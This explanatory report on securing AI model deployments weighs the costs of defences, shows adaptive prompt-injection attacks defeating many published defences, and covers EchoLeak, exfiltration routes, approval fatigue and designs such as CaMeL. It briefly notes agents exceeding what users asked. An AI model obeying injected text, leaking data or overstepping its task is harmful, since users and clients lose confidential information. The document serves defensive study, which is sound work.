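| Pictures | Ordinary accuracy, undefended and defended | Accuracy under the strongest attack, undefended and defended | Break-even share, default attack | Break-even share, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.2%, 99.1% | 0%, 88.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
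| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 83.0%, 73.8% | 0%, 7.3% | 33% | 56% |
| Small photographs (Tiny ImageNet) | 53.0%, 46.3% | 0.4%, 9.4% | 24% | 43% |

For digits, the defence is worth using even if attacks are very rare, although the 0.1-point loss amounts to one picture in a test of 1,000. For photographs, it is worth using only if attacks make up a large part of the model's traffic. The last two columns show that a weak test makes a defence look more worthwhile than it is. Newer defences have scored higher, so a team would need current results for its own task before deciding.

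### When attacks cost more than ordinary errors

Errors don't all cost the same. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, use the example of a bank's model that approves a loan by mistake. An honest customer may return the money, or a court may order it, whereas a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If an error on an attacked input costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even share becomes

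s = a ÷ (a + r × g)

With r = 100, the original 7.1% falls to 0.08%, or one input in about 1,300. A bank and a photo-sorting app could therefore compare the same two models and rightly choose different ones.

Raff and colleagues use a simpler version of this calculation. They assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and that a robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others. With equal costs, the robust model is worth using only if its loss of accuracy is smaller than s times the ordinary model's accuracy. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs come from attackers, the robust version has to be at least 94.05% accurate. Both assumptions favour the robust model. If logit pairing had worked that well, its break-even share would have been about 2.8% instead of 7.1%.

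Training adds to the cost. Raff and colleagues report that a robust model can easily need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one, and a company that retrains every quarter pays for this each time. Suppose the robust model in their example is 94.5% accurate. Over a million inputs, it would make about 4,500 fewer errors than the ordinary model. If it cost an extra £90,000 to train, each error would have to cost more than £20 to justify the expense. Below 94.05% accuracy, it would make more errors than the ordinary model and wouldn't be worth having even if training were free.

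They conclude that most companies shouldn't build robust models yet. This conclusion depends on attacks being rare, and the likelihoods they give for each type of attack are their own judgements.

A company can check the share of attacks in its own traffic by having people carefully examine a random sample of inputs, which Raff and colleagues recommend anyway. If attackers supplied 7.1% of inputs, a sample of 41 would contain no attacks only about 5% of the time (0.929⁴¹ ≈ 0.05). A small audit can therefore rule out a share that high, but ruling out 0.08% would take about 3,900 inputs. The examiners must be able to recognise attacks, and a clean audit is weak evidence about next year's traffic.

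### What can replace a robust model?

Raff and colleagues think companies can often change the surrounding system instead. They consider attacks that make a model misclassify an input realistic for the average company, but only when the attacker has little or partial knowledge of the model. They don't consider poisoning or attacks that extract information from a model realistic for such a company. They argue that an attacker who knows everything about the model probably has an easier route, just as someone who could secretly alter a hospital's scans could more easily alter the written diagnosis.

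One suggested defence against poisoning is to digitally sign each item of training data together with its label. If anyone changes either one later, the signature no longer matches. This would have helped the solar-power company whose devices signed their readings but whose labels were unsigned. An attacker could still corrupt the data before it is signed, or get a job labelling it.

To stop a model from revealing its training data, a company can use differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of randomness so that the model's answers depend very little on any one person's record. Rare cases are the hardest to hide, so the company might also group them into a single "other" category. Both changes make the model somewhat less useful.

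A company can make misclassification harder to exploit by requiring users to register with a payment card, or by adding hand-written rules that are difficult to get round. Regular retraining also shortens the time for which each attack works. A card requirement would not help the email firm, though, because its attackers are strangers sending ordinary mail.

Raff and colleagues apply these ideas to eight well-known attacks. In one, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes (realistic fake video of real people) to get past a tax office's face-recognition check. They then submitted false invoices and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and given each one a cryptographic key for signing invoices, so that a fake face would not have been enough to submit false ones.

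The antivirus maker Cylance had fewer options. To avoid false alarms, its product kept a list of features found in harmless files. Outsiders extracted the list and added some of those features to malware, which the product then classed as harmless. Cylance couldn't hide the product from attackers because it sold copies to home users. Raff and colleagues consider a more robust model one of the few workable defences here.

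Across the eight cases, they find robust models most useful when a company ships its model to customers who can take it apart, or when a breach has already exposed the model or its data. They recommend that governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build on take robustness seriously now, and that everyone else plan for it in the longer term, once attackers' easier routes are closed.

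Their selection of cases doesn't clearly favour either side. They left out attacks that used no machine-learning technique, so robust models should be needed more often in these eight cases than in a typical list of incidents. On the other hand, they proposed the alternative fixes after the fact and didn't test them.

Unlike a bank or a government, the email firm has little reason to pay for robustness itself. Its supplier does, because it sells a model that many businesses build on, and it can spread the cost over all its customers.

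### How wrong can the guesses be?

Nobody at the firm knows that a credential leaks once in 20 years. The team can still ask how far each guess would have to move before it changed the decision:

| Decision | Guess | The decision changes if |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce per-user credentials | 5% chance of a leak each year | The chance is below 1.1% |
| Prefer the filter to approval | The filter stops 80% of hostile emails | It stops less than about 65% |
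| Prefer the filter to approval | Approval costs £100,000 a year | It costs less than £85,375 |
| Reject adversarial training | 0.1 skilled attempts a year | There are more than 8 |

Two of these decisions would still be right if the team's estimates were wrong by a factor of four for leaks or a factor of 50 for skilled attackers, so the team can stop arguing about those numbers.

The choice between the filter and approval could easily go the other way, depending on how many minutes an approval takes and how well the filter works on mail written to beat it. A two-week trial could give a reasonable estimate of the approval time, and testers who know about the filter could help estimate how well it works on such mail. The trial should also include planted mistakes, because if employees approve messages without reading them and catch only two-thirds as much as the team assumed, approval saves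 about £97,000 and no longer covers its own cost.

Some guesses are also wrong for the same reason. A new attack tool that makes hostile emails more likely to succeed may also help thieves phish the administrator. The team should therefore try a set of pessimistic figures together, as well as changing one figure at a time.

### Losses the firm could not survive

At a 5% chance per year, a credential leak that costs £4 million has an average cost of £200,000 a year, but the firm would lose the full £4 million at once. The chance of at least one leak in ten years is about 40%. If the firm has £1 million in reserve, that leak could close it down, regardless of what it saved in other years.

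Measures that reduce expected loss equally can also leave the firm with very different risks. A measure could cut the expected credential loss by 90%, to £20,000 a year, by making leaks either ten times rarer or a tenth as costly. Over ten years, rarer leaks would still leave the firm with about a 5% chance of losing £4 million, while less costly leaks would leave it with a 40% chance of losing £400,000, which it could survive.

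Per-user credentials should help mostly by reducing how much a leak exposes, since each one opens a single mailbox. But if the firm stores all 500 in one place, a thief who gets in can still read everyone's mail. The "90%" in the team's table doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the team has to check where the new credentials will be stored.

For such losses, it is better to set a limit before comparing prices. The firm might decide, for example, to accept no more than a 1% chance per year of losing over £1 million. The present credential breaks that limit, so the firm would have to replace it or shut off the assistant's access to the mailboxes, even if the replacement cost £250,000 a year and saved only £180,000. The team can identify which losses need a limit from the list of unacceptable outcomes it wrote at the start.

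### Losses that other people bear

So far, the team has counted only the firm's losses. When the assistant sends one client another client's contract, the £6,000 covers the firm's apologies, legal advice and lost business, but the client whose prices a competitor has seen may lose far more.

Counting that loss could reverse the choice between the filter and approval. The filter's net gain is £14,625 higher, but approval prevents eight of the ten wrong attachments expected each year and the filter prevents none. If each wrong attachment costs clients more than about £1,830 that the firm doesn't repay, approval is better for the firm and its clients combined, though the filter would still look better in the firm's own accounts.

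This problem grows with the size of the harm, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a breach cost clients £40 million and the firm went bankrupt after paying £4 million, its expected-loss calculation would include only the £4 million. A supplier is in a similar position when a weakness in its model harms people who use its customers' products but have no contract with the supplier.

The team can add a column for losses to outsiders but may not have a good way to estimate them. It might price a leaked contract by asking clients. Pricing a disabled person's lost support or a cancelled visa would be much harder, and the people affected might reasonably reject any figure. For harms like these, setting a limit on how often they may happen is more honest than setting a price, and the people who would suffer them should have a say in that limit.

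## When does fixing one weakness at a time fail?

The email firm's filter fixes only one weakness, because the assistant can still read strangers' text, see confidential files and send messages. The firm should choose the filter over approval only while the filter stops more than about 65% of hostile emails, and attackers can change their emails to get past it.

A point fix is likely to fail when four conditions hold together:

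- Attackers can adapt to the fix.
- Trying again costs them little.
- The weakness is one of many with the same cause.
- One success is enough.

Suppose a hostile email works 10% of the time and a thief sends ten. If the attempts are independent, the thief has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). A fix that lowers the success rate to 1% per email cuts this chance to about 10%. But sending more emails takes little effort, and 100 of them raise the chance to 63%. If the thief finds a wording that the fix doesn't catch, each email works 10% of the time again, and ten are enough for a 65% chance.

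An operator can sometimes remove one of the conditions that make a fix fail instead of improving the fix. David C expects attackers will usually have to refine a prompt injection before it works, so he recommends logging the model's failed attempts to use tools. The operator can then respond before an attempt succeeds, which makes retrying risky for the attacker.

### Bugs and spam

A patch usually fixes an ordinary software bug completely. After Microsoft updated FFmpeg in its video application, an attacker could not exploit the old flaw by rewriting the malicious playlist and would have had to find a different bug.

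Spam filters are never completely fixed, but operators can keep them useful by updating them. Gilmer and colleagues explain that this depends on who moves first. If spammers choose a trick without regard to the filter's details, their messages have something in common, so the operator can collect examples and train a new filter on them. This stops working when attackers tailor each message to the current filter, because the messages no longer share a stable pattern that a new filter could learn.

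Fixing one weakness at a time also fails when attackers find new weaknesses faster than the operator can fix them. If spammers need a week to think of a new trick and the operator needs a day to block it, spammers have a working trick about one day in seven. They always have one if the operator needs a month.

Spam meets three of the four conditions for failure, since spammers adapt, retry cheaply and can disguise an advert in countless ways. It doesn't meet the fourth because one delivered advert earns the spammer almost nothing and wastes only a few seconds of the recipient's time. Similarly, Gilmer and colleagues note that companies often assume a motivated attacker could fool a machine-learning malware detector, and use it where attackers have little reason to try, such as recognising known families of malware. The hostile email to the firm's assistant is different because a single success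 gives the thief a contract.

### Eighteen broken image defences

Researchers in image recognition spent years fixing one weakness at a time. Three papers by Carlini and Wagner, one of them written with Athalye, showed that 18 defences were weaker than their designers had reported. Some of these defences tried to detect altered images by their unusual statistics. This can work against an attacker who has never seen the detector, but Carlini and Wagner designed their attacks to evade the detectors. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented some of these reversals, because few papers said whether their defence was meant to stop existing attacks or to withstand all future ones.

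They also describe a warning sign they call hardness inversion, in which a paper reports that its defence holds up better against an attacker who can read the model than against one who can only send it queries. This can't be true of the defence itself, because the first attacker could ignore the extra information and do whatever the second one does. Such a result usually means the attack software got stuck and the tester mistook this for robustness. A company can check a supplier's test results for the same pattern.

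The MNIST defence by Madry and others was an exception because it held under its own rules, which let an attacker change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Madry and others had trained their model directly against such changes. But the model still responded to parts of the picture that a person would ignore, which left many other ways to mislead it. Gilmer and colleagues defeated it with background changes and random lines. They doubted that better scores under the same rules would have helped, because their background changes were too large for any such limit to cover.

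### What a certificate guarantees

Some researchers have tried to end the cycle of defence and attack with mathematical guarantees. A certified defence calculates a distance around each input within which no change, by any method, can alter the model's answer. In a popular version called randomised smoothing, the operator makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and uses the most common answer. The more one-sided the vote, the larger the guaranteed distance r:

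r = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the amount of noise, p₁ is a cautiously low estimate of the winning answer's share of the vote, and p₂ is a cautiously high estimate of the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, r is about 0.64. Turning one pixel of a black-and-white picture from black to white moves the picture by a distance of 1, which is more than r, so this certificate would not cover a one-pixel change.

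In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that people misread these certificates. A certificate guarantees only that small changes to the input won't change the model's answer, which may still be wrong. For example, a malware detector that labelled every file harmless would get a certificate for every file, including the malicious ones. If an attacker altered a picture before it reached the model, the certificate may only mean that the wrong answer would survive further small changes.

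The guarantee also applies only to the kind of change it measures, so it would usually not cover a rotated picture. Attackers who can see the certificates also learn where they need not search, so Cullen and colleagues want operators to keep the certificates private.

Unlike the 18 broken defences, a certificate guarantees that no attack can change the model's answer if the original input is clean, the answer is correct and the attacker can't exceed the certified distance. But the operator of a deployed system rarely knows whether any of these conditions holds. Cullen and colleagues think the only reliable information the method currently gives an operator is that an input has no certificate. The operator might send such inputs to a person for review. Cullen and colleagues also worry that a "guaranteed" model will lead companies to neglect other protections, but this is a judgement about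 how buyers behave.

### Twelve defences for language models

Defences for language models have followed a similar course in about three years. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of old attacks or with general-purpose attack software. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence.

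| Kind of defence | Name | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Further training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check that relies on a secret | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
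| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the others deal mainly or partly with prompt injection. The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but they do show how misleading the fixed tests were. On one standard set of tasks, old attacks beat Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time and MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. Secrecy also did little to protect MELON, since the attack software beat it in three-quarters of cases without any information about the defence.

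More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. Of the scenarios that both the people and the software tried, the software succeeded in 69% and the people collectively succeeded in all.

Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, and let their software see the detectors' confidence scores, which many real attackers could not. They were testing whether anyone could beat the defences, so their results don't show what an attack would cost a criminal. They still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, because detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. The email firm therefore has a reason to buy the filter, but not to trust a supplier's claim that it stops 99% of attacks.

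### Tests in 2026

Newer models resist old attacks well. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models as browsing agents on 1,024 tasks with hostile text in the web pages. The original attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks. The testers then let an attacker revise each attack, for up to 64 attempts in all.

| Model | Original attack | After up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
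| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

The three models not in the table ended between 92% and 96%. A buyer who relied on the fixed test would have ranked Kimi K2 ahead of Sonnet 5, although Kimi K2 did far worse once the attacker could adapt. The attacks on Sonnet 5 mostly changed what it told the user. They succeeded only 7.9% of the time when the goal was to change something in an application.

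Separate defences for web agents did no better. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found that adaptive attacks on two kinds of agent succeeded about 92% of the time on average. One defence, SnapGuard, had looked effective on one kind of agent, where fixed attacks succeeded 15.9% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded 80.6% of the time.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine defenses for secrets in a model's instructions. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The one defense that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it.

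*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack usually counted as a success only if it triggered a harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so the attackers were not running out of ideas.

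At the lowest of those rates, the 200 hostile emails the firm expects each year would produce one success on average. The true figure could well be lower, because contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to trigger, while strangers writing to the firm would have to guess both.

By the autumn of 2026, attacks saved from this competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To find out whether that meant the problem was solved, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind set 16 cooperating AI agents to attack seven models in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts per scenario (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 2026). In one scenario, a user asks for a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the model record false health readings.

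Gemini 4 Argon did best, withstanding the attackers in 87% of scenarios for the first 150 attempts and in 66% for all 320. None of the other six models withstood all 320 attempts in more than 10% of scenarios, and the three models that anyone can download did so in 1% each.

The result depended heavily on which model the attacking agents ran on. When they ran on weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon withstood the first 150 attempts in every scenario. Its 87% came from a test in which the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself. A system that scores well against this year's attackers may therefore score worse once better models become available, even if nobody changes the system.

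Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google normally places around its models. They also deliberately gave the attackers harmless goals, to measure whether a model ignores a stranger's instructions rather than whether it recognises harmful ones. A model that records false health readings might still refuse to send out a confidential file. But they point out that an attacker can sometimes build a harmful result from several harmless-looking steps.

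### Why the cause remains

Parameterised queries deal with the cause of SQL injection, but David C sees no equivalent for language models. Researchers try to detect attacks, mark which text is data, or train models to prioritise instructions. In his view, each method adds a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one.

David C prefers to compare a language model with a "confused deputy", security engineers' name for a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can normally fix such a program by making it check whose request it is carrying out. He calls a language model "inherently confusable" because it can't reliably identify whose request a piece of text is. He still recommends marking external text, since this makes attacks harder, but tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop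 prompt injection. He suggests that an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not want to use a language model for that job.

Model developers have reached similar conclusions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible lies. Filters usually miss these attacks because detecting them requires recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

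OpenAI and David C therefore recommend limiting what a misled model can do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an early test of one such design, in which an attack written to bypass the design did no better than a standard one.

OpenAI's view, like David C's, is a judgement about current technology and not a proof.

### How good are the best trained models?

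OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports the most impressive figures for a trained defence. GPT-Red is a model OpenAI built to attack its other models. OpenAI trained it together with models that were learning to resist it, so both sides had to keep improving, and then used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in 2,000. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 1,400 for an even chance of success.

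An early version of GPT-Red discovered a family of attacks that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that the training didn't make the model less capable or more likely to refuse ordinary requests, whereas many image defences had raised the error rate on ordinary images.

OpenAI's method searches for new attacks during training, so it does more than fix one weakness at a time and should do better than the trained defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Those defences had learned from attacks that their developers had prepared in advance or found with weak methods. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, only training that searches for new attacks as it runs has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

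The same history is a reason for caution about the 0.05% figure. It comes from OpenAI's own test and measures how well GPT-5.6 Sol resists the attacker it trained against. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, which is how a hostile email reaches the firm's assistant. Neither Kurakin and colleagues nor *BrowseSafe++* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so their results can't confirm or contradict OpenAI's figure.

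OpenAI also argues for fixing individual weaknesses quickly. It trained an automated attacker to target the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker can see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't. It found an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent against that class of attack and released the improved version to all users.

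This is the spam filter's strategy, except that the defender tries to find new attacks before they are used. It makes attacks require more effort, even if the work never ends. OpenAI says it is finding new kinds of attack before they appear in the wild, but gives no figures for how often it does so. If a user's agent can send money, one late repair could be costly.

### What the EchoLeak repair left in place

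EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers demonstrated in June 2025, could expose any documents and mail that Copilot could retrieve for the victim. Microsoft's point fix worked. It closed the demonstrated route before any known victim was harmed, and Microsoft could hardly have left that route open while it redesigned the product. But the fix could not change how language models process text. Six months later, David C wrote that current models still enforced no boundary between instructions and data. An assistant that reads outsiders' emails alongside confidential files therefore remains open to other attacks of the same kind.

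ChatGPT had the same problem in the same year. Outside researchers showed OpenAI an email that manipulated ChatGPT when a user asked it to research the day's messages, and the attack worked half the time in testing. Microsoft's repair would not have protected ChatGPT's users because the two products share no code, even though their weaknesses had the same cause.

When the email firm reads about a flaw like EchoLeak, its team should test whether the same attack route works on its own assistant and, if so, close that route. The team should then record the repair date next to "hostile email" in its threat model but leave the entry open.

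## What do larger design changes look like, and what do they cost?

A larger design change starts from the assumption that the model will sometimes make mistakes or fall for an attack. The rest of the system must limit the harm to what its owner can accept. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to agents in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current language models, but they believe that a carefully designed system may stay secure even if its model is vulnerable. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

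The idea is much older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for computer security. One is least privilege, under which every program and user should work "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, 2005). Its main purpose is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, but it also makes deliberate misuse harder.

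The email firm needs what the glossary of the 1975 paper calls confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. The firm's rented model is such a program, and nothing currently prevents it from releasing the data it uses.

Most research on attacks against models does not consider larger design changes. Eykholt and colleagues examined the 31 defences against evasion in an open-source IBM toolbox for testing AI security. All 31 either filter the model's input or are meant to improve the model's performance under attack.

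### Removing, narrowing, undoing and checking

Removing a capability gives the strongest protection, because neither an attacker nor a model acting in error can use a tool that isn't there. It also leaves less to test, which is the reason *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives for economy of mechanism, another of the eight principles.

But the team has to remove the right capability. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of a computer, does not prevent misuse of the functions it allows. If the email firm sandboxed its assistant but still let it send mail, a hostile email could still make it send a contract outside the firm.

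Narrower permissions, such as the per-user credentials that the email firm considered, limit how far a failure can spread. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential doesn't settle which actions its holder may take, so a company also has to check whom an agent is acting for and whether the task is allowed. Even then, an agent can do more than its user asked without exceeding its permissions, as software practitioners described in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026).

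Making an action reversible limits the harm from mistakes that someone notices in time. This works well for changes to a company's own data, such as deleted mail. Raff and colleagues apply it to training data, where a company that keeps signed versions can restore one from before an attacker tampered with the data. Disclosure is harder to reverse, because the company can't make a stranger forget a contract they have read. The email firm can at most hold outgoing files for a few minutes so that the sender can cancel them.

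An independent check helps if it fails for different reasons from the thing it checks. In tests on video, Evtimov and colleagues found that physical objects made to fool a vision model worked in some frames and failed in others, so sudden changes in the model's answer may reveal an attack. They also recommend combining different kinds of sensor, since an attacker then has to fool several at once. Volvo's emergency braking could have been an independent check in the Uber crash, but Uber had turned it off.

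A persuasive email can't change the result of ordinary code that compares the client named on a contract with the recipient, although the code will be wrong whenever the firm's records are wrong. A second model is a less certain check, since one input might fool both models.

### Keeping private data, strangers' text and the outside world apart

Some capabilities are dangerous mainly in combination. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker who can insert text the agent reads can make it fetch private data and send it out.

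Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this weakness. The suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This has to be done carefully, because an agent without a tool for sending messages can still send data by putting it in the address of a web page or image that it loads, or in a link that the user clicks. The email firm's assistant searches the web, so removing its sending tool would not be enough.

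Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

The third property is broader than Willison's and covers an agent that deletes mail as well as one that leaks it. Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which a spam email tricks into forwarding its user's inbox. Each of the three possible redesigns has an obvious drawback:

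| What Email-Bot gives up | Change to the design | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | It can't help with strangers' mail, and a thief may take over a friend's account |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It works without them, for instance in a test environment | It can't manage a real inbox |
| Free communication | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | It needs a person's time or can't write to anyone new |

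An agent can sometimes move between these designs during a task. It might search the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal system. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta says the agent should not work without supervision, such as human approval.

Meta reports no tests of the rule, which relies on the fact that blocking any one step stops the theft. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't deal with an agent's own mistakes. For example, an assistant that reads only trusted mail can still confuse two people named Harris and send a contract to the wrong one.

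Limiting Email-Bot to trusted recipients also leaves some attacks possible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hostile email could make an assistant ask one of the user's coworkers to approve something sensitive or ignore a security alert. Such a message could do harm without leaving the company.

### When people approve without looking

Asking a person to approve an action is an example of separation of privilege, one of the 1975 principles. As with a safe-deposit box that needs two keys, a single accident or deception is then not enough to defeat the protection. The approval step adds no protection if the person approves every request.

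People often grant permission without understanding what they are allowing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older research in which few users paid attention to, or understood, the permission screens shown when installing software. Security researchers use the term "approval fatigue" for the tendency to approve agents' requests without examining them after seeing too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt hadn't made clear what would happen. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains.

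Showing people fewer prompts may not stop them from approving actions that go too far. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants wrote standing rules for when an agent had to ask their permission. Their agents carried out 148 actions that went too far, 133 of which the participants had approved. These participants saw fewer prompts about such actions than people using the other two designs, but approved more of the actions. The comparison isn't quite fair, since they saw prompts only for actions they had earlier chosen to review. It still shows that people who ask to decide case by case may decide badly.

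Designers can require human approval only for the actions where it matters most. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing users whether they can undo an action, and adding a stronger warning if they can't.

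Another way to reduce prompts is to let an agent act freely inside a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that this cut prompts in Claude Code, its programming agent, by 84%. The protection then depends on the sandbox being configured correctly. Anthropic's models, for example, reached three real organisations because a test environment had an unintended internet connection.

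### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and others proposed in 2025, leaves less to human judgement. In the 1975 glossary, a capability is an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access something. CaMeL labels pieces of data with where they came from and who may access them, and ordinary code checks the labels before the agent acts.

Suppose an employee at the email firm asks the assistant to send Harris the signed contract at the address in her latest email. Going by Tallam and Miller's description, CaMeL would handle the request in the following steps.

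**Planning.** A "privileged" model sees the employee's request but none of the mail. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, along these lines:

```
email = latest_email("Harris")
address = extract_address(email)
contract = find_file("Harris, signed contract")
send(contract, address)
```

A second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and must return an email address. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward every contract, the model may try to obey, but the program has no step for forwarding contracts and accepts only an address from this model. An attacker could still make the model return the wrong address.

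The software labels the address as coming from an outsider's email and the contract as confidential. The labels stay with the data through any later steps.

Before the program sends anything, a permission policy written in ordinary code checks the labels. Tallam and Miller report that, by default, CaMeL rejects any tool use that directly or indirectly involves untrusted data. The address came from outside, so the contract is not sent.

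The check does not depend on recognising the hidden instruction, so rewording the instruction would not help the attacker. But the check would also block the message if Harris had written the email herself and given her real address. The employee would then have to supply the address or use one from a source the firm trusts.

Tallam and Miller say that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do jobs such as banking and booking travel while exposed to hostile text. They blame many of the failures on a policy that treats all untrusted input as equally risky. They give no completion rate for the same agent without CaMeL, so we can't tell from the 67% how much the protection reduces the agent's usefulness. The figure also deserves some caution because they cite a different paper, on data poisoning, as the source for CaMeL.

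### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is harmless. If an employee copies a paragraph from a phishing email into the request, the privileged model reads it as part of the employee's instructions.

CaMeL also restricts the agent's actions more tightly than the text it writes. A hidden line in a document might appear in the agent's summary as an instruction to the employee to forward the file to an outside address. If the employee does so, CaMeL can't block the transfer, because the agent didn't send the file.

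Data can also leak through the program's behaviour. Tallam and Miller give the example of a loop that uses a secret number to set how many times it requests a web page. Each request may be harmless, but anyone who can count them learns the number. An error that occurs only if a secret meets some condition reveals whether it does, and the program's running time can also reveal information. Designers can cap the number of repetitions, combine requests, or make success and failure look the same from outside.

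Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, also propose screening the user's request and checking the agent's answers for suspicious text. Both measures rely on detectors, so the firm deploying the agent shouldn't count them as part of CaMeL's protection.

### Six patterns for agents

CaMeL belongs to a broader family of designs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns and apply them to ten kinds of agent. All six work by preventing an agent from doing arbitrary tasks.

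| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get it to pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the details, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the hostile document itself misjudged |
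| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees outside text; another reads it and has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model produces |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and models without tools, as in CaMeL | Change the details |
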